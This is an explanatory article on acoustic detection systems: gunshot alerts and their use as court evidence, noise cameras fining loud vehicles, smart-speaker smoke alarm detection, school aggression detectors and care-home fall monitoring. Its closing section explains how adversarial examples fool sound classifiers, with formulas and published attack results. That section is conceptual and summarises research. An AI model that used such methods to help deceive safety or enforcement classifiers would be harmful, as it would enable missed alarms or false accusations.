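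Sensors can also reinforce an area's reputation. Alerts add to the record of suspected gunfire in covered neighbourhoods, while unreported shots elsewhere go unrecorded. If a city then uses alerts to decide where to send patrols or install more sensors, its decisions partly reflect where it placed sensors before. Confirmed shootings with victims are a safer guide because police usually learn of them with or without microphones. Outsiders may be unable to check where the sensors are. WDET reports that, under an agreement with the company, even Detroit's police and city officials do not know the exact locations.

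Evidence on unequal enforcement is limited. VerBruggen reports that Piza and colleagues found similar racial disparities in Chicago police actions after alerts and after 911 calls. The Policing Project (2023), a centre at New York University, studied St. Louis County and found no sign that the system worsened disparities in arrests. The centre had received funding from ShotSpotter, and the company's chief executive sat on the centre's advisory board. Even with similar disparities per response, alerts can increase the total number of stops if they add thousands of responses in the same neighbourhoods.

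### Alerts as evidence in court

A judge may have to decide whether an alert justified a stop. The law article *Bang!* argues that officers who arrive because of a ShotSpotter alert should not be allowed to use the reported sound as grounds for suspicion. A less sweeping position is that an alert can support a suspicion that someone fired a gun, but is almost no evidence of who did. If half of all alerts are real and officers find five people on the block, each person has on average a 10% chance of being the shooter, even if the shooter always stays.

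At a trial, the prosecution may use an alert to show that a gun was fired at a certain place and time. Its strength depends on how much more often the system sends an alert for a gunshot than for another bang. With recall *R* and false alarm rate *F*,

$$\text{odds after the alert} = \text{odds before the alert} \times \frac{R}{F}$$

In the hypothetical city from earlier, the classifier and reviewer together send an alert for about 90% of gunshots and 0.1% of other bangs, so *R*/*F* is about 900. Only one bang in 1,000 there is a gunshot, so the odds after an alert are about 9 to 10, a probability of 47%, though a jury might take the ratio of 900 as near-certainty. Independent evidence that is ten times as likely after a real shot would raise the probability to 90%. A witness who heard the same bang adds less, because a firework can fool both the witness and the system.

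A court therefore needs *F* as well as *R*, both measured with known gunshots and fireworks in surroundings like those of the case. It also needs the human reviewers' error rate and a record of any changes they made to the label, location or number of shots. Even small location errors matter, because a circle with a radius of 25 metres, the distance the company uses to judge accuracy, covers almost 2,000 square metres and can include several homes.

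These figures are largely missing for ShotSpotter. 1619 Education quotes Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, who objected that prosecutors were using a method that was neither transparent nor independently evaluated. The Pittsburgh test only partly addresses this objection because it did not measure false alarms and the company's own staff published it.

In Chicago, a defendant named Michael Williams asked for a hearing on whether ShotSpotter alerts were reliable enough to use as evidence. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal organisation, filed a brief supporting him in May 2021. Its lawyers had found that 85.6% of police responses to alerts over 21 months led to no criminal case report. That figure was relevant to how much weight an alert should carry as evidence, but as with other confirmation rates, the court could not use it to determine how often the system was wrong.

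## Noise sensors and automatic fines for loud vehicles

Cities use networks of microphones to map noise over months, which helps officials decide where to send inspectors. They also use noise cameras to identify loud vehicles, and these readings can lead to a fine. If the map is wrong, the usual result is a wasted trip for an inspector, because somebody still has to measure the noise on site before the city can penalise anyone. Drivers can lose money because of a noise camera's mistake, and nobody can measure the sound again by the time the letter arrives.

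### New York's noise map

New York's SONYC network, short for Sounds of New York City, has more than 50 street sensors and was meant to ease the city's difficulty in responding to noise complaints. *SONYC* (Bello, Silva and colleagues, 2018) reports that New Yorkers made about 834 noise complaints a day, while the city had about 50 inspectors for noise from sources such as construction and ventilation. Inspectors took more than five days on average to respond, by which time the noise had often stopped.

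The team compared 11 months of complaints from around Washington Square with recordings from 17 sensors. Half of the complaints were about construction between 6 p.m. and 7 a.m. The city's noise code treats a sound 10 decibels above the background as a potential violation, and the sensors picked up such sounds for 94% of these after-hours complaints. Inspectors observed no violation in 89% of the cases and issued no tickets.

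Late inspections probably explain much of this gap, but the 94% is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 324 loud events the team found, 78 came from sources other than construction, mostly sirens and traffic. Bello and colleagues do not report how often the sensors picked up equally loud events on nights without a complaint. The team also could not check whether some builders had permits for night work.

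Loudness alone doesn't show whether a sound is a jackhammer or a siren, so the project also needed a classifier. In *SONYC-UST-V2*, Cartwright, Cramer and colleagues (2020) worked with the city's environment department to choose 23 labels that cover common causes of complaints, and sorted them into eight groups. They trained a simple classifier as a starting point for other researchers. The table compares its average precision across all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect, with the score of the volunteers who labelled the same clips.

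| Group of sounds | Volunteers | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Human voice | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Engine | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Impact without machinery | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Music | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Alert signals, such as horns and sirens | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Machinery impact, such as jackhammers | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Dog | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Powered saw | 0.37 | 0.11 |

The classifier did well on voices and engines but badly on the construction noise that inspectors most need to find. People struggled with construction noise too. Three volunteers labelled each clip, and their agreement was only 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The test clips were newer than the training clips but came from sensors the team had already used in development, so the scores leave out much of the domain shift that a new street would bring. *Audio-Based Pedestrian Detection in the Presence of Vehicular Noise* (2025)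 still described the transfer of such models between urban environments as underexplored.

Adding the time and place of each recording barely changed a simple classifier's scores. It did help more elaborate systems in a 2020 contest, according to *A Strongly-Labelled Polyphonic Dataset of Urban Sounds with Spatiotemporal Context* (2021). But a classifier that uses this information may report drilling whenever it receives an unclear sound from a block where drilling was common in its training recordings.

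Bello and colleagues wanted the system to detect repeated night-time jackhammering around a building site and send inspectors there. Suppose a sensor on a street without any construction records 200 clips a night, and the classifier mistakes 2% of them for jackhammers. Those four false detections every night could look like repeated jackhammering. Officials could allow for the error rate if it were the same everywhere, but a loading dock with rattling shutters might produce far more false detections than its neighbours. Inspectors would then go to the dock, while a real building site whose machines the classifier fails to recognise would get lower priority. Listening to a few clips before sending inspectors would prevent many of these trips.

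Sensor placement can misdirect inspections even if every label is right. Most of the early sensors were in Greenwich Village, Manhattan. Manhattan residents were already more than twice as likely to complain as people in other boroughs, although the city's health department had found noise about equally disruptive in Manhattan, Brooklyn and the Bronx.

### From a loud engine to a number plate

Noise cameras have spread beyond a few pilot cities. In the United States alone, New York, Knoxville, Miami Beach and Santa Fe have tried or adopted them, according to TechSpot's *Your loud exhaust could get you fined* (2026). One of the best-documented systems is Hydre, developed by Bruitparif, a French noise-monitoring association. In *Test d'un radar sonore sur 4 tronçons routiers urbains*, Magnin and Thomson (2024) explain how it works and report on a trial in Geneva for the Swiss environment office.

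Hydre sits on a pole about four metres above the road and has two units with four microphones each. It measures the peak level in dB(A), decibels weighted to match human hearing, and works out the direction and distance of the loudest source. It then calculates how loud the vehicle would have been from 7.6 metres away, so that the same limit can apply to both lanes. In open air, the level of a small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. For a measured level *L* at distance *d*, the usual correction is therefore

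$$L_{7.6} = L + 20\log_{10}\left(\frac{d}{7.6}\right)$$

A reading of 80 dB(A) from 10 metres becomes 82.4 after correction for distance. If the vehicle was only 8 metres away, the correct figure is 80.4, so the two-metre error adds two decibels. Walls that reflect sound also make the calculation less accurate.

If the corrected level is above the threshold, the software takes a few seconds of video from before and after the peak, finds every vehicle in it and selects the one in the direction of the sound. It drops the case if it finds no vehicle or more than one in that direction. Two more cameras read the number plate from the front and the back. Hydre then encrypts the file and sends it on, and a police officer would check it before anyone received a fine.

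### Four streets in Geneva

The Geneva trial ran on four streets between June and October 2023, without fines. The threshold was 80 dB(A) on the two faster roads and 77 dB(A) on the two with a 30 km/h limit. Hydre flagged 7,271 of about 630,000 passing vehicles, or 1.2%. About 70% of those flagged were motorcycles and scooters, although about nine in ten motorcycles and scooters passed without triggering it.

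Magnin and Thomson checked Hydre's readings against approved sound meters. The readings were on average 2.3 dB(A) lower than those of a reference meter placed away from the pole, and single readings varied by about 3 dB(A) around that average. Magnin and Thomson consider this normal for a prototype without official approval, and suspect that the protective cage, the metal plate behind the microphones and the microphones themselves contributed to the error. The device also lost about 10% of its operating time because its memory was full, so some loud drivers went undetected, but this fault does not cause false accusations.

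An error of two decibels can change which vehicles are fined. On the first street, Hydre recorded 2,642 passages at 80 dB(A) or more, 1,812 at 82 or more and 724 at 85 or more. If the limit were 80 and every reading were 2 decibels too high, only the 1,812 passages that read at least 82 would have broken the limit. The other 830, or 31% of those flagged, would have been legal. If the limit were 82 and every reading were 2 decibels too low, which is close to what happened in Geneva, all 2,642 would have broken the limit, but 830 of them would not have been flagged.

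The average error therefore favoured drivers, but a single reading could still be too high. If Hydre's errors follow a bell curve, a motorcycle that produces 80 dB(A) where the limit is 82 has about an 8% chance of a reading over the limit. Correcting only the average error would raise that chance to about 25%, because readings would be higher on average but vary just as much.

A safety margin of 5 decibels would cut the motorcycle's risk from 25% to about 1%. Geneva police used an equivalent margin for speed during the trial, counting drivers as speeding only when they were more than 5 km/h over the limit. The noise margin would also let many offenders go, since raising the threshold from 80 to 85 decibels on the first street removes nearly three quarters of the detections.

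### The wrong vehicle

A noise camera's typical error is to attribute the noise to the wrong vehicle. Magnin and Thomson mention this risk when vehicles drive close together, when a van half hides a motorcycle, and when the light is poor, which was a particular problem because the prototype had no night camera. In these cases they want an officer to watch the video and listen to the recording.

They conclude that Hydre reliably excludes ambiguous cases, but they do not report how many cases it discarded or how many of the 7,271 matches were wrong. To measure how often it makes wrong matches, they would have had to send vehicles of known loudness through ordinary traffic and count how often the system picked the right one.

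Discarding ambiguous cases works only if the software can recognise them. If a van completely hides a motorcycle, the video shows a single vehicle in the right direction, so the case doesn't look ambiguous. An officer might notice that the engine sounds like a motorcycle's, but the sound would help less if one car hid another. The rule also favours motorcyclists who ride in groups, since they are harder to single out than those riding alone.

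The harm from a wrong match depends on what happens next. In the Australian state of Victoria, officials review each detection and may then order the owner to take the vehicle to a testing station, according to techAU. An innocent owner loses a few hours, and owners are fined A$1,221 only if they ignore the order or keep driving an excessively noisy vehicle. However, a test on a stationary vehicle cannot show how somebody drove it. Dubai is much harsher. According to Gulf News' *Dubai's noisy drivers face fines as 218 vehicles are seized*, driving a noisy vehicle there brings a fine of 2,000 dirhams (about $545) and 12 licence points, and police using patrols and monitoring devices issued 518 fines and impounded 218 vehicles in October.

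### New York's summonses

New York has used noise cameras to fine drivers for several years. The cameras mark the source of the noise with a red dot on a panoramic image, and city staff decide whether to send the vehicle's owner a summons. In 2025, the cameras captured 15,994 events and staff issued 1,691 summonses, according to the NYC Department of Environmental Protection's *2025 Annual Report for Noise Camera Enforcement Program*.

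Staff therefore took no action on 89% of the events. The department does not explain why, but sirens, unreadable plates and doubtful matches could all contribute. The share varied widely between sites. A camera on East 36th Street led to summonses for 21% of its events, and one on Tillary Street in Brooklyn for 1%. The cameras captured about 44 events a day and the programme had eight inspectors, so staff probably had far more time for each case than the reviewers of gunshot alerts. But a high rejection rate does not show how many wrong matches staff approved.

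Owners can contest a summons before a city tribunal.

| Outcome of the 2025 summonses | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Owner defaulted | 965 | 57% |
| Reissued or rescheduled | 290 | 17% |
| Found in violation | 214 | 13% |
| Owner admitted the violation | 176 | 10% |
| Adjourned or settled | 26 | 2% |
| Dismissed | 20 | 1% |

The department points out that the tribunal dismissed only 1.2% of the summonses. That figure doesn't measure the error rate, because more than half of the owners defaulted, meaning they did not respond or appear, and nobody argued their side. If 5% of the 965 defaulted summonses had gone to the owner of the wrong vehicle, the dismissals would include none of those 48 mistakes.

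A better comparison leaves out owners who defaulted or admitted the violation, and cases still open. The tribunal found 214 owners in violation and dismissed 20 cases, so it dismissed 8.5% of the cases it seems to have decided after a dispute. That figure probably overstates the error rate for all summonses, since people with a good defence are more likely to contest. A dismissal also doesn't always mean that the camera was wrong. In 2022, the tribunal dismissed 9 of 102 summonses, and most dismissals up to 2024 involved drivers who had sounded their horn to avoid danger, which state law allows, according to NYC Department of Environmental Protection's *Annual Report for Noise Camera Enforcement Program* (2025). In those cases, the camera may have measured the right sound from the right car.

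The city could estimate the error rate by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of summonses, including those that nobody contested. Reviewers could still miss a hidden vehicle, so tests with vehicles of known loudness would also be necessary.

Many owners also ignore the penalty. The city imposed $1,472,265 in 2025 and collected $308,229, about a fifth.

### Official approval and the wait in France

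Speed cameras and breath analysers generally need type approval before their readings can support a penalty. For type approval, an official laboratory tests a model against a written specification and certifies the design. Calibration is a separate step in which a technician checks an individual device against a known sound. The company that supplies New York's noise cameras also calibrates them regularly.

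Approval of a noise camera has to cover the whole chain, not just the sound meter. Even with a class 1 meter, the more accurate of the two classes in international standards, the software can attribute the noise to the wrong car. France's national testing laboratory, LNE, had to draw up a specification for this, with the help of trials on a track in Nantes, according to DREAL Pays de la Loire's *La lettre du bruit des transports terrestres en Pays de la Loire* (2026). Buzzarena's *Un nouveau radar arrive début 2027* reports that the approval tests included vehicles that crossed or overtook each other, outside noise and changes in temperature.

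France authorised a trial of noise sensors for fining loud vehicles in 2019 and started it in seven areas in January 2022. According to *Proposition de loi relative au déploiement des radars sonores* (Chevrollier, 2025), fines were to begin once LNE, the national metrology laboratory, had approved the devices, but technical adjustments took too long and the two-year trial ended without any fines. Bron, near Lyon, removed its device after four years without a fine.

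Lyon Capitale's *À Bron, le radar antibruit démonté avant même les premières amendes* reports that the Bron device counted almost 8,000 vehicles a day and a level above 85 dB(A) only about once every two days, or roughly one vehicle in 16,000. On such a street, a camera that wrongly flagged one in 16,000 ordinary vehicles would produce as many false cases as true ones. To show with 95% confidence that errors are rarer than that, testers would need about 48,000 ordinary vehicles to pass without a false detection. That would take six days in Bron, provided that somebody independently checked every detection.

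On 13 November 2026, the manufacturer MicrodB announced that LNE had approved its dBFlash City noise radar, the first such approval in France. Approval of Bruitparif's newer Hydre is still pending, according to Buzzarena's *Le premier radar anti-bruit est homologué en France* (2026). Clubic's *Le premier radar sonore a obtenu son homologation en France* notes that the date and number of the certificate are unknown. Without the certificate, outsiders can hardly check how accurate the device had to be, or how often it was allowed to identify the wrong vehicle.

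Approval does not yet allow fines. Parliament must first change the traffic code, and the government must then issue decrees. The Senate passed a bill in February, but the National Assembly has yet to debate it. Buzzarena expects the first checks in late 2027, with a standard fine of €135 for vehicles louder than 85 dB(A) on urban roads with speed limits of up to 50 km/h. Cerema, a public research agency, plans to measure noise before, during and after installation to see whether drivers change their behaviour, according to Social Mag's *Radars sonores* (2026).

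Fines may be unfair even if the camera is accurate, because drivers have a speedometer but no noise meter. An unmodified car or motorcycle can exceed 85 dB(A) under hard acceleration. The noise level in French registration papers doesn't help drivers predict this, because testers measure it beside the exhaust of a stationary vehicle. In Switzerland, the lack of a meter helped stop the fines. Conseil d'Etat de Genève's *Réponse du Conseil d'Etat à la question écrite urgente de Julien Nicolet-dit-Félix* (2026) includes a cantonal legislator's account of the decision. In that account, the federal government relied on a legal opinion that treated the missing meter as an obstacle, although the country's conference of public prosecutors disagreed. In December 2025, the federal government instead chose roadside displays that warn loud drivers. Geneva's government, which wants fines, calls that outcome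 "totally unsatisfactory" but cannot impose them without a federal law.

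## Listening alarms in homes, schools and care

Smart speakers, fall detectors and aggression detectors all produce false alarms, but their worst failure is usually a missed event, because people rely on them when nobody else is around to notice. If a smart speaker misses a smoke alarm, nobody is notified, whereas a driver whom a noise camera wrongly flags at least gets a letter and can contest it.

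### Why a missed event goes unnoticed

A missed event raises no alert, just like a night when nothing happens, so the owner can learn of it only from another record, which may be poor. *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* describes the same difficulty with a system that used cameras, not microphones. Of the 74 falls analysed, the AI system detected 39, and the care facility's ordinary reports covered only 21. Staff who checked the system against their own reports would have learned of at most 21 of its 35 misses.

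In a private home, real events may be too rare to reveal a fault in the speaker. If a speaker misses half of all smoke alarms and the household has one fire in ten years, the owner will probably not notice the fault before the fire. Owners can test the speaker instead, and Amazon's *Sound Detection FAQs* tells them to hold down the smoke alarm's test button until it has sounded for at least 30 seconds. A successful test shows only that the speaker worked that day, in that room, with the doors as they were.

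### How a listening alarm goes silent

Many failures happen before the classifier receives any sound. *AI in Long-Term Care* notes that fall detectors can fail because a sensor breaks or somebody removes it. Google's *Troubleshoot sound detection for speakers and displays* says the feature "won't work while your speaker or display is playing audio", so a speaker left playing music to make an empty house seem occupied cannot detect a breaking window. The feature also needs mains power, Wi-Fi, sufficiently recent software and a microphone that is switched on. A closed door can also block the sound.

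Some of these failures trigger a warning, but it does not always reach the people who need it. The speaker announces when someone turns its microphone off, but a housemate who comes home later will not hear the announcement. Google's *Learn about sound detection for speakers & displays* explains that the detection settings apply to everyone in the home, so one person can turn the feature off for the whole household.

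The service can also end while the device keeps working. In 2023 Amazon shut down Alexa Guard, a free service, and moved smoke alarm detection to a plan costing $5.99 a month, according to CE Pro's *Amazon to Shutter Alexa Guard in Favor of New Paid Service* (2023). SafeWise's *Alexa Guard No Longer Supported* reports that glass-break detection moved to the paid plan too. Amazon emailed its users, but anyone who missed the email might not have noticed the change, because the speaker still played music and answered questions. Even subscribers have no sound detection until they turn it on. Google's version also requires a subscription, and Android Authority reports that a payment problem now pauses it, so an expired bank card could presumably stop a speaker from detecting smoke alarms.

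A software update that raises average accuracy can still make a speaker worse at detecting one household's alarm, and the owner would have to repeat the test to find out. Google updates the software for its home products every couple of weeks, and Android Authority's *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* lists sound detection among one update's improvements.

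A purpose-built device avoids some of these problems. Ring's *Smoke and CO Listener* runs on its own battery, and Ring tells customers to mount it within three to five inches of the smoke alarm. It responds to the standard evacuation signal, three half-second beeps that repeat every four seconds. But when a Ring customer called moss tested a new smoke alarm, it gave two beeps and the spoken word "Fire", and the Listener did not react. Ring's staff replied that the two products seemed to be incompatible, which the customer might have discovered during a fire if they had not run the test.

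Smoke alarm notifications can be unreliable even when each part of the system is reliable. For a notification to reach someone's phone, the smoke alarm must sound, and the smart speaker must have power, a microphone that is switched on, a clear path for the sound, no music playing, a Wi-Fi connection, a valid subscription and permission to send notifications. If each of these eight conditions held 98% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would hold together only 85% of the time. This figure does not account for classifier mistakes or for noise played deliberately to deceive the classifier.

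### Certified alarms and makers' warnings

A smoke alarm has to pass tests for both false alarms and missed fires. The US standard is UL 217, whose current tenth edition was revised in January 2026, according to Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2026). Heizman and Michael, in *UL 217, Standard for Smoke Alarms Published with New Technical Requirements*, describe a pair of tests in which the laboratory exposes the alarm first to cooking smoke, which should not set it off, and immediately afterwards to burning polyurethane foam, which should. The Pittsburgh test of ShotSpotter had no equivalent of the cooking smoke. Heizman works for the alarm maker Kidde, and Michael works for UL Solutions, which certifies alarms. Both therefore have reasons to praise the standard, but its requirements are specific enough to check.

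Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2022) lists many of the rules for smoke alarms. An alarm must respond to each type of flaming test fire within four minutes. Manufacturers must either use electronic parts of documented reliability or make the alarm sound a warning when a part fails. Other rules cover firmware updates, a missing-battery indicator and an end-of-life signal. Several of these rules make otherwise silent failures audible.

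Makers of consumer devices offer warnings instead. Apple's *Get alerts for smoke and carbon monoxide detectors*, which covers the HomePod speaker, has the bluntest wording of the four.

| Maker | Device | Current wording |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Speakers and displays | "isn't a replacement for an alarm system" |
| Apple | HomePod | "should not be relied upon in circumstances where you may be harmed or injured" |
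| Amazon | Echo speakers | "may not detect the sound of all smoke detectors and carbon monoxide detectors" |
| Ring | Smoke and CO Listener | "does not detect fire, smoke or carbon monoxide" |

The warnings are honest, and the makers cannot control where people put their speakers. But none of the warnings includes a figure for how often the device misses an alarm, so a buyer cannot tell whether it will miss one in a thousand or one in three. The warnings also fit poorly with how the features work. Apple labels the HomePod's notification "CRITICAL", yet warns customers not to rely on the feature in an emergency.

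People with hearing loss will find that advice hardest to follow. Apple lists the iPhone version, which recognises 15 sounds, among its hearing features, with a similar warning. A deaf person may have no other device within reach that responds to a smoke alarm. UL 217 does cover accessories that alert by touch and alarms with a low-frequency tone, which may alert people with hearing loss better.

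Certification also has limits, since the alarm on the ceiling may be 15 years old or have no battery. Heizman and Michael say alarms need to be replaced within ten years, and acknowledge that people disable alarms that go off whenever they cook.

### Aggression detectors in schools

In 2019 the news organisation ProPublica tested an aggression detector that was in use in hundreds of schools, hospitals, banks, shops and prisons, according to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database. The detector was a Louroe microphone running software from the Dutch company Sound Intelligence. Kao and Gillum explain in *Methodology* that the software scores the sound dozens of times a second, from 0 to 1, for signs of an aggressive or strained voice. It raises an alarm if the score stays above a threshold for long enough. It does not use loudness, because that depends on how far away the speaker is.

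The reporters bought the device and rewired it so they could also feed it recordings. They recorded 40 students aged 15 to 18 at two high schools, using a ceiling microphone with the same characteristics as the device's. During about two hours of group games such as Pictionary, nobody was aggressive or pretended to be, yet the software triggered 565 times, or about once every 13 seconds. Shouts and screams caused 402 of these false alarms, and loud discussion, laughter and cheering caused most of the rest. Kao and Gillum don't regard this rate as typical of a school day. Guessing games are unusually noisy, though schools have many other noisy hours.

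In a second test, pairs of students acted out anger and fear and screamed on request. Human listeners judged which screams sounded convincingly aggressive.

| Sound | Triggered | Did not trigger | Share that triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive scream or shout | 30 | 35 | 46% |
| Other scream or shout | 17 | 33 | 34% |
| Cough | 4 | 7 | 36% |
| Laughter | 16 | 38 | 30% |
| Singing | 3 | 13 | 19% |

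The software missed more than half of the aggressive screams. They were only about 1.4 times as likely to trigger it as other screams, and with so few clips even that difference could be due to chance. A teacher who cannot see the students therefore learns very little from an alarm about whether a scream was aggressive. Acted screams may differ from real ones, so the software could detect a larger or smaller share of aggressive screams in a real attack.

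High-pitched, rough sounds tended to trigger the software, but it often missed very high shrieks. Ordinary speech set it off 27 times, and the speaker was a girl every time. Quiet anger did not trigger it, so a student could threaten another in a low voice without setting off an alarm.

Sound Intelligence suggested that the detector missed the shrieks because the device may not process the highest frequencies, and because shrieks may resemble the baby cries that the company had labelled non-aggressive in its training data. The company accepted that the detector was imperfect but called it a valuable early warning system when properly calibrated. Calibration changes how high a sound must score, and for how long, to trigger an alarm. It does not change which sounds score highly, so a school that uses it to stop alarms for laughter will probably also miss more screams.

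### A fall detector in 18 homes

Sound-based fall detectors appeal to older people who dislike wearing a pendant or a watch. *In-Home Evaluation of the Neo Care Artificial Intelligence Sound-Based Fall Detection System* (2024) describes a 12-week trial in 18 households of people aged 65 or over who were at risk of falling. Participants kept a log of falls, which the researchers compared with the system's records so they could count the falls it missed.

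The system activated 4,939 times, nine times for falls and 4,930 times for everyday household sounds, or about three false activations per household per day. Its precision was 0.2%, so anyone who had to check every activation would have found a real fall about once in 550 checks. An activation did not necessarily bring anyone to the home, since the study measured the system's response to falls separately.

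The system detected 9 of the 12 falls in the analysis, a recall of 75%, but with so few falls the true figure could be from about 43 to 95%. Participants logged 28 falls and other events, and the researchers excluded 16 because they happened outside the home or while the device was offline. Excluding them makes sense in a test of the classifier, but a fall at home while the device is offline still goes undetected. The system detected 32% of all 28 events, though it could not be expected to detect those outside the home.

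Participants said they felt more secure with the system, even though it missed a quarter of the falls it could have detected. That feeling is valuable to someone who lives alone, but it becomes dangerous if it leads them to stop carrying a phone or a daughter to stop calling every evening.

### When an alarm replaces an older check

Some care homes have deliberately replaced routine checks on residents with acoustic monitoring. Drovers House in Rugby, England, began trialling it in April 2016. Night-time falls dropped by 34% in a year, and the home ended its hourly visits to bedrooms, according to *Care home residents get lullabies, better sleep and fall down less*. The monitoring company Ally Cares says its alerts gave the manager of another home the confidence to leave longer gaps between checks.

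There are good arguments for fewer visits. NHS England points out that rounds disturb residents' sleep and that staff can miss signs of trouble between rounds. BCP Council (2026) describes a pilot in which six homes also had fewer falls and ambulance callouts. But without a comparison group, a drop in numbers at one home could have other causes. Nguyen, Wark and colleagues (2025), in *PD210 Sustainable Innovation In UK Care Homes*, assessed the technology in four homes run by the company that owns Drovers House. They concluded that it could identify residents who were up and active and reduce the risk of falls, but could not predict or prevent them.

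The effect of dropping the rounds depends on what happens to the falls that the alarm misses. Suppose staff reach a resident *a* minutes after an alert and make rounds every *g* minutes. If falls are spread evenly through the night and the alarm has recall *R*, then

$$\text{average wait} = R\,a + (1-R)\,\frac{g}{2}$$

The table uses a response time of five minutes, a ten-hour night and the 75% recall from the Neo Care trial. Recall in care homes may be quite different.

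| Night routine | Average wait after a fall | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly rounds, no alarm | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Hourly rounds and alarm | 11 minutes | 1 hour |
| Rounds every four hours and alarm | 34 minutes | 4 hours |
| Alarm, no rounds | 79 minutes | 10 hours |

Adding the alarm to hourly rounds cuts the average wait by nearly two thirds. If the alarm replaces the rounds, the average wait more than doubles, and some residents lie on the floor until morning. The alarm alone would need a recall of about 92% to match the average wait under hourly rounds, and the few residents it missed would still wait much longer.

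Night monitoring is attractive partly because it could save staff time, which creates pressure to drop rounds. *Can Technology Use Alleviate Workforce Needs in Finnish Assisted Living Services?* notes that monitoring can reduce the need for rounds, but that research on its direct effects on staffing is largely missing. Replacing rounds with sensors is riskier still when the sensors depend on Wi-Fi, as they do in the council's pilot. One network fault could stop monitoring in every bedroom at once, whereas a tired care worker who skips a door leaves one resident unchecked until the next round.

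## How altered sound deceives a classifier

A person can also cause a missed event or a false alarm on purpose with an adversarial example, which is a sound altered to deceive the classifier. The change is sometimes so slight that a listener may not notice it. Researchers can make these examples work nearly every time when they give the classifier an audio file directly, but there is much less evidence that they work through a microphone on a street.

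### Many small pushes in one direction

A recording is a list of numbers, *x*, with a correct label *y*. The loss *L* measures how far the output of the classifier *f* is from that label. The attacker looks for a change *d* that makes the loss as large as possible, without altering any single number by more than a small limit ε:

$$\max_{d}\ L\big(f(x+d),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |d_i|\le\epsilon\ \text{for every } i$$

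An attacker can deceive a classifier by adjusting the recording to increase the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, while leaving the network's weights unchanged. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label instead reduces the loss for that label.

A toy classifier with four inputs shows why small changes to a sound can be enough to deceive a classifier. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, subtracts 0.6, and reports a gunshot if the score is above zero.

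| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | |
| Original sound | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 (gunshot) |
| Change | −0.06 | +0.06 | −0.06 | +0.06 | −0.24 |
| Altered sound | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.16 | −0.04 (no gunshot) |

The attacker lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, so all four changes push the score down. Raising every input by 0.06 would have left the score at 0.20, because the pushes would cancel. Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler (2019), in *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, give the formula for the smallest change that takes a linear classifier like this one to its boundary. With *w* for the weights and *s* for the score, it is

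$$d = -\frac{s(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Here the squared weights add up to 4, so each input has to move by 0.05, and anything beyond that changes the label.

The advantage of deliberate changes over random noise grows with the number of inputs. In a linear classifier whose weights are all 1 or −1, changing each of *n* inputs by ε in the worst direction moves the score by *n*ε, while changing them in random directions typically moves it by only √*n* × ε. The deliberate change is therefore twice as effective with four inputs, and about 141 times as effective with the roughly 20,000 numbers in a ten-second spectrogram. A neural network isn't linear, but it often behaves almost linearly over very small changes, and an attacker can recalculate the best direction after each small step.

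### Attacks with full access

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's internal parameters and can calculate how each change to the sound affects the loss. Subramanian and colleagues tried this on the five networks from the 41-class contest mentioned earlier. They first added white noise, which is random and equally strong at all frequencies, at 1% of the sound's power, and this changed the label of 21% of clips. The two best attack methods changed more than 99% of labels with alterations averaging about a thousandth of that noise's power. The altered clips sounded almost identical to the originals.

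The new labels did not depend on acoustic similarity to the original sounds. One method most often made the classifier label sounds as "tearing", whatever they had been labeled before. Getting a cello labeled as a violin took about as large a change to the sound as getting it labeled as a snare drum. People can understandably mistake a firework for a gunshot, but a classifier under attack can confuse sounds that have nothing in common. A list of sounds that people confuse is therefore a poor guide to which labels an attacker can produce.

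### What compression, echo and noise undo

The attacks on files were precise but easily disrupted. In their follow-up, Subramanian and colleagues applied changes to the altered clips that often happen when a sound is played and recorded. They did the same to the original clips to see how much damage the changes did by themselves.

| Treatment | Altered clips that kept the attacker's label | Altered clips with the correct label again | Altered clips with another wrong label | Original clips that lost the correct label |
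|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3, 128 kbit/s | 83.7% | 15.7% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| MP3, 48 kbit/s | 45.0% | 50.2% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Loss of frequencies above 8,000 hertz | 42.4% | 47.9% | 9.8% | 14.2% |
| Echo of a large hall | 4.1% | 67.1% | 28.8% | 17.2% |
| White noise at 1% of the sound's power | 3.4% | 73.7% | 22.9% | 13.3% |

With echo and noise, the classifier rarely gave the attacker's label, but it usually still did after ordinary MP3 compression. An altered file may therefore still work when uploaded or sent to a classifier, even if it fails when played through a loudspeaker.

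The table is less reassuring for missed events, because any wrong label is enough for an attacker who wants to hide a gunshot. Adding noise still left 26% of altered clips with a wrong label, and adding echo left 33%. About half of those errors might have happened without an attack, since noise and echo also led to wrong labels for 13 to 17% of the original clips. Results were worst for gunshots. On one network, neither treatment restored the correct label to any altered gunshot, although the test included only a few.

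### Attacks without access

In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the classifier's parameters. The attacker can build the altered sound against a substitute network and hope that it also fools the target, a property called transfer. In the first experiments by Subramanian and colleagues, at most 10% of altered clips transferred from one network to another, and for most pairs of networks far fewer did.

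A year later, Subramanian, Pankajakshan and colleagues reported a much higher rate for some targets in *A Study on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*. They used one of the networks as the substitute and the other four as targets.

| Target network | Any wrong label | The attacker's chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| Same spectrogram settings, recurrent design | 41.4% | 23.6% |
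| Same spectrogram settings, gated design | 43.9% | 30.6% |
| Different spectrogram settings | 8.9% | 0.2% |
| Raw samples instead of a spectrogram | 4.5% | 0.2% |

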